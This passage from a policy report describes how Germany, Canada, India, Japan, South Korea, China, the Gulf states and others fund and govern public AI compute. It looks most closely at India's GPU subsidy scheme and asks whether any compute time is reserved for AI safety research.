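JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre near Aachen, was Europe's first exascale supercomputer and ranked fifth in the world in November 2026. Its budget is about €500 million, including several years of running costs. EuroHPC pays half, and the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. Under the 2021 voting rules, countries hold half of the votes on JUPITER's contracts, and Germany would hold that entire half because no other country contributes.

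Thomas Lippert and Kristel Michielsen were directors of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre when Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated the machine in September 2025. Astrid Lambrecht chaired the board of the whole research centre. Dorothee Bär, minister for research, technology and space since May 2025, was the federal sponsor. Fabian Kohler represents Germany on the EuroHPC board.

Germany's three national supercomputing centres, in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching, belong to an alliance called the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing. The alliance allocates national computing time through scientific competitions, while EuroHPC allocates the European share of JUPITER. A German safety researcher can therefore apply to either body, and both judge the project alongside other kinds of science.

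### Canada

François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. Its budget was up to C$2 billion over five years, split among all three ways of supplying compute. Up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers. The AI Compute Challenge offered up to C$700 million to support commercial data centres, and the AI Compute Access Fund offered up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time.

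Champagne moved to the finance ministry in March 2025, and Anita Anand briefly took over the industry portfolio. In May, Prime Minister Mark Carney made Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster and Canada's first minister for AI, responsible for the strategy. Nipun Vats represents Canada on the EuroHPC board, but Canada has no vote on plans to buy machines. Under the 2021 statutes, countries hold half of those votes, which are divided among EU member states only.

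In December 2024, the first large award, of up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models. Cohere planned to use the funding for computing at a new data centre in Ontario run by the American company CoreWeave.

In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government announced C$925.6 million over five years for large-scale public AI infrastructure. About C$800 million of this came from money it had already set aside, so adding the whole sum to the original C$2 billion would overstate the total.

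Canada also created an AI safety institute in November 2024. The 2024 budget gave it C$50 million, separate from the C$2 billion for compute in the same package. The institute can spend that money on research, but the budget item did not reserve any time on the public machines.

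## Who runs the programmes in Asia, the Gulf, Brazil and Australia?

India pays part of researchers' and start-ups' bills for using privately owned computers. Japan does the same but also owns two large public computers, and South Korea buys chips that cloud companies run. In the Gulf, state-backed companies own the data centres, and in China two central agencies plan where data centres go. The office-holders named in this section for countries other than India are those of 2025, and some may have changed jobs since.

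### India: a minister and a new chief executive

Ashwini Vaishnaw, minister for electronics and information technology, is the political sponsor of the IndiaAI Mission. The Cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion, or $1.2 billion). PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists wider access to computing, Indian-built AI models and at least 10,000 GPUs as its aims.

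Abhishek Singh, a career civil servant, was chief executive when the compute scheme launched in January 2025, according to Digital India's *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet (2024) had extended his posting at the ministry until 20 June 2026, "or until further orders". On 31 March 2026 the committee moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs national exams. Business Today's *India AI Mission head Abhishek Singh to move from MeitY to NTA* (2026) notes that the transfer came a month after India's AI summit, which drew complaints about logistics and security, and that the testing agency was also under scrutiny. The article gives no reason for the move.

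The post stayed empty for two months. Saurabh Vijay then received it as an "additional charge", according to IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026). The mission announced on 5 June that he had started. He also heads the Unique Identification Authority, which issues identity numbers to more than 1.3 billion people. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that he trained as a civil engineer and previously oversaw spending in Maharashtra's finance department. Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at the ministry, became chief operating officer at the same time. Because Vijay runs two organisations, Shrivastava probably handles much of the daily work.

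### How India's compute scheme works

The scheme starts with a tender in which cloud companies bid a price per GPU-hour for each type of chip. India's electronics ministry invited applications in August 2024, and 19 companies had bid by the November deadline, according to MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). In the first round the government approved ten companies with 18,693 GPUs, more than two-thirds of them Nvidia H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Later rounds added more, and the listed providers now include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. Business Standard counts 14 providers, while a government reply to parliament in August 2026 gives 15.

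Users register on a government portal with an institutional ID, a short project proposal and a list of what they need. According to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), senior researchers get GPUs automatically if chips are free and they request no subsidy and no more than 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours. It says students need an endorsement from their institution, and start-ups need one from a ministry-backed centre. The Centre is a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science, and its project had support from Amazon's cloud business.

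A review committee judges requests for a subsidy or a larger allocation on the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and on the team's experience. It can subsidise up to 40% of the cost, and the mission publishes the decisions monthly.

The official price is ₹65 per GPU-hour (about 75 US cents), which PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) puts at nearly a third of the global average. Not every user can get that price. The lowest bids averaged about ₹115 after three rounds, and the full subsidy reduces that average to ₹69. For an H100, the lowest bid was about ₹140, so the user pays at least ₹84.

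### Listed, installed and used

By February 2026 the scheme had listed more than 38,000 GPUs, nearly four times the original target, plus 1,050 of Google's AI chips. Listed GPUs are not necessarily in operation. In June 2025 providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

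On 17 February 2026, Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026). In early November, Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, on the ministry's website, still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand". That notice is undated and could be old, but Business Standard described a round for only 10,000 new GPUs in October, so the expansion seems to be behind schedule.

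Usage figures are harder to interpret. The August reply to parliament, covered by the news agency ANI in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), lists 237 subsidised projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours. That is fewer GPU-hours than the Swiss team needed for Apertus alone, and would equal about ten days of use for each of 38,000 GPUs.

The count of 9.3 million hours probably leaves out the companies that build India's own language models. A full subsidy on those hours at the average price would cost about ₹43 crore, but the Centre for Society and Policy found that the mission had committed about ₹440 crore in subsidies by November 2025. The mission gives the model builders better terms than other users, covering their actual computing costs and adding 25% for expenses such as data and staff. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) estimates that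 over 85% of the compute subsidy went to Indian generative models, so a few developers have received most of the subsidy from a scheme that ministers present as broad access.

### The compute share of the budget

Only ₹4,563 crore of the mission's ₹10,372 crore, or 44%, is for compute. Most of the rest is for developing models, financing start-ups and training students. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, a committee of India's parliament, published the mission's yearly figures in March 2026:

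| Financial year (from April) | First budget (₹ crore) | Revised budget (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 (to 31 December) |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | not yet set | not yet known |

The mission had therefore spent about ₹276 crore by the end of 2025, less than 3% of its total budget, with more than a third of its five years gone. The committee asked the ministry to explain the low spending. Takshashila's figure of more than ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidy "disbursed" is four times what the whole mission had spent, so it can't be cash paid out by then. It most likely counts subsidies approved but not yet paid.

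Low demand may be part of the problem. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," an unnamed official told Business Standard in October. The government plans to let providers sell spare GPU hours abroad at commercial rates. In the latest round it will also buy five years of GPU time itself and pass the hours on to users as they apply.

This moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the state. Five years on 10,000 GPUs is 438 million GPU-hours. At ₹115 each, those hours would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the mission's entire compute budget. Users would cover part of that, but they would pay only for the hours they use.

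### India's state-owned machines

India also owns public supercomputers, mainly through the National Supercomputing Mission. The Department of Science and Technology and the electronics ministry jointly steer the mission, and the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) carries it out with the Indian Institute of Science. E. Magesh was C-DAC's director general in January 2026.

C-DAC's main AI machine, AIRAWAT, reaches about 0.41 AI exaflops when linked to an older machine, compared with 21 for Britain's public AI machines. An hour on an AIRAWAT GPU can cost about ₹160 without a subsidy, more than the private providers' average bid.

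The IndiaAI Mission also plans to own some hardware, with a target of 3,000 GPUs that the ministry calls "sovereign". By August 2026 the government had ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system for a Delhi data centre belonging to the National Informatics Centre (NIC), which runs the government's computer systems. Singh used to head NIC too, but Priyank Bharti took over on 21 May 2026, according to Informatics' *Shri Priyank Bharti, IAS Assumes Charge as Director General, NIC* (2026), so the mission's chief executive no longer controls the site.

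Safety research has a small budget, and the scheme's published procedure reserves no compute hours for it. Vaishnaw announced an AI Safety Institute at the same event where he announced the first GPUs, but the mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" component has ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2% of the total. By December 2024 the mission had chosen eight projects under this component, including work on auditing algorithms and making models forget data. Safety isn't among the review committee's criteria, so a safety team that wants a subsidy has to argue that its work has national importance or social benefit.

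### Japan

Japan's main public AI supercomputer is the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI). The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a research body under the economy ministry, opened it in 2018. Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, led the design with AIST researchers including Hirotaka Ogawa and Ryousei Takano. Companies could use it from the start, which was unusual for a public supercomputer.

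Ogawa and Takano also worked on ABCI 3.0, which opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs. AIST runs it with a commercial subsidiary, AIST Solutions. Kazuhiko Ishimura, who previously led the glassmaker AGC, became AIST's president in 2020.

The economy ministry also supports private compute. Its GENIAC programme, which began in February 2024, pays part of the computing bill for companies and laboratories that develop large AI models. In April 2024 the ministry separately offered five companies up to ¥72.5 billion to build AI computing facilities, with the largest share for Sakura Internet. Ryosei Akazawa became economy minister in October 2025.

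Matsuoka left the ABCI project in 2018 to direct the Kobe computing centre of RIKEN, Japan's largest public research institute. The centre runs Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer from June 2020 until 2022. Fugaku has no GPUs, but RIKEN plans to replace it around 2030 with a machine that combines Fujitsu processors and Nvidia GPUs. Makoto Gonokami has been RIKEN's president since 2022. The education and science ministry funds the work.

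Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024, but no share of ABCI, GENIAC or Fugaku is known to be reserved for it. GENIAC exists to help Japanese developers build models, so safety work is most likely to get compute time there as part of a model-building project.

### South Korea

Bae Kyung-hoon, who had led LG's AI research arm, became South Korea's science minister in July 2025 and gained the rank of deputy prime minister that October. His ministry used about 1.46 trillion won, roughly $1 billion, from a 2025 supplementary budget to buy around 13,000 advanced GPUs. The Korean companies NHN Cloud, Naver Cloud and Kakao agreed to install and run them. The ministry planned to give most of the computing time to universities, start-ups and developers of Korean AI models.

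The ministry wanted public bodies to own 51% of the company that would build a larger national AI computing centre, and to have the right to make the private partners buy back the public stake. Two calls for bids in 2025 attracted no bidders. The ministry then cut the public share to below 30% and dropped the buy-back right. In October, a consortium led by Samsung SDS bid to build the centre in Haenam, in the south-west. The plan was for 15,000 GPUs by 2028.

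The new terms made it possible to build the centre but gave the state less control over it. Public users would depend on the access terms in the contract, as with the EU's gigafactories. South Korea has had an AI safety institute since November 2024, but again, no share of the GPUs or the planned centre is known to be reserved for it.

### China

China's best-known compute policy is East Data West Computing. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, launched it with other departments in February 2022. The policy steers new data centres towards eight national hubs, several of them in western regions with cheap land and electricity, and connects them to users in the east. Zheng Shanjie has chaired the commission since 2023. The National Data Administration, which opened under the commission that year, now coordinates much of the work. Its first head was Liu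 Liehong, a former chairman of the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom.

The two agencies plan and coordinate, while telecoms companies, cloud companies and local governments build the data centres. According to the commission, direct investment in the hubs had reached more than 43.5 billion yuan, about $6 billion, by mid-2024. That figure covers ordinary data centres as well as AI compute, and combines state and company money.

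China publishes national totals for computing capacity, but does not regularly report how many AI chips each hub has, who uses them or how much the central government has paid. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a public AI compute budget to compare with India's, and no share for safety research is known. The city vouchers that cut start-ups' costs are easier to follow because the cities publish the terms.

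### The Gulf

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of its president, combines roles that other countries separate. In 2025 he chaired both G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and MGX, a state-backed investment company that buys stakes in AI firms and data centres at home and abroad. Peng Xiao was G42's chief executive.

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The partners announced it in May 2025 with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, on a five-gigawatt campus. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

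Saudi Arabia separates policymaking from operation more clearly. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the government agency for data and AI policy, and Abdullah Alghamdi has been its president since 2019. Humain, a company that the sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025, builds the data centres. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, and Tareq Amin, who previously ran the digital business of the oil company Aramco, became its chief executive.

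Both countries put state money into compute, but these ventures are public compute only in a limited sense. The plans announced in 2025 were mainly for commercial customers and government services, with no known share for academics or safety researchers. A government could direct compute hours to its universities through a company it controls. But unlike in India, users can't apply under published rules, and outsiders can't check who received what.

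The US government also limits the ventures, because American companies need its licence to export advanced AI chips to either country. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. The Gulf states own the companies and the land, but the US government can decide how quickly the sites grow.

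### Singapore, Brazil and Australia

In 2024, Singapore set aside up to S$500 million for high-performance computing for AI, under Josephine Teo, its minister for digital development. Luciana Santos, then Brazil's science minister, led the country's AI plan that year. It proposed R$23 billion over four years for AI as a whole, including an upgrade of the Santos Dumont supercomputer near Rio de Janeiro. Australia mostly relies on two general research centres, the National Computational Infrastructure in Canberra and Pawsey in Perth. Tim Ayres, its industry minister, announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, but the institute has no known reserved time on either centre's machines.
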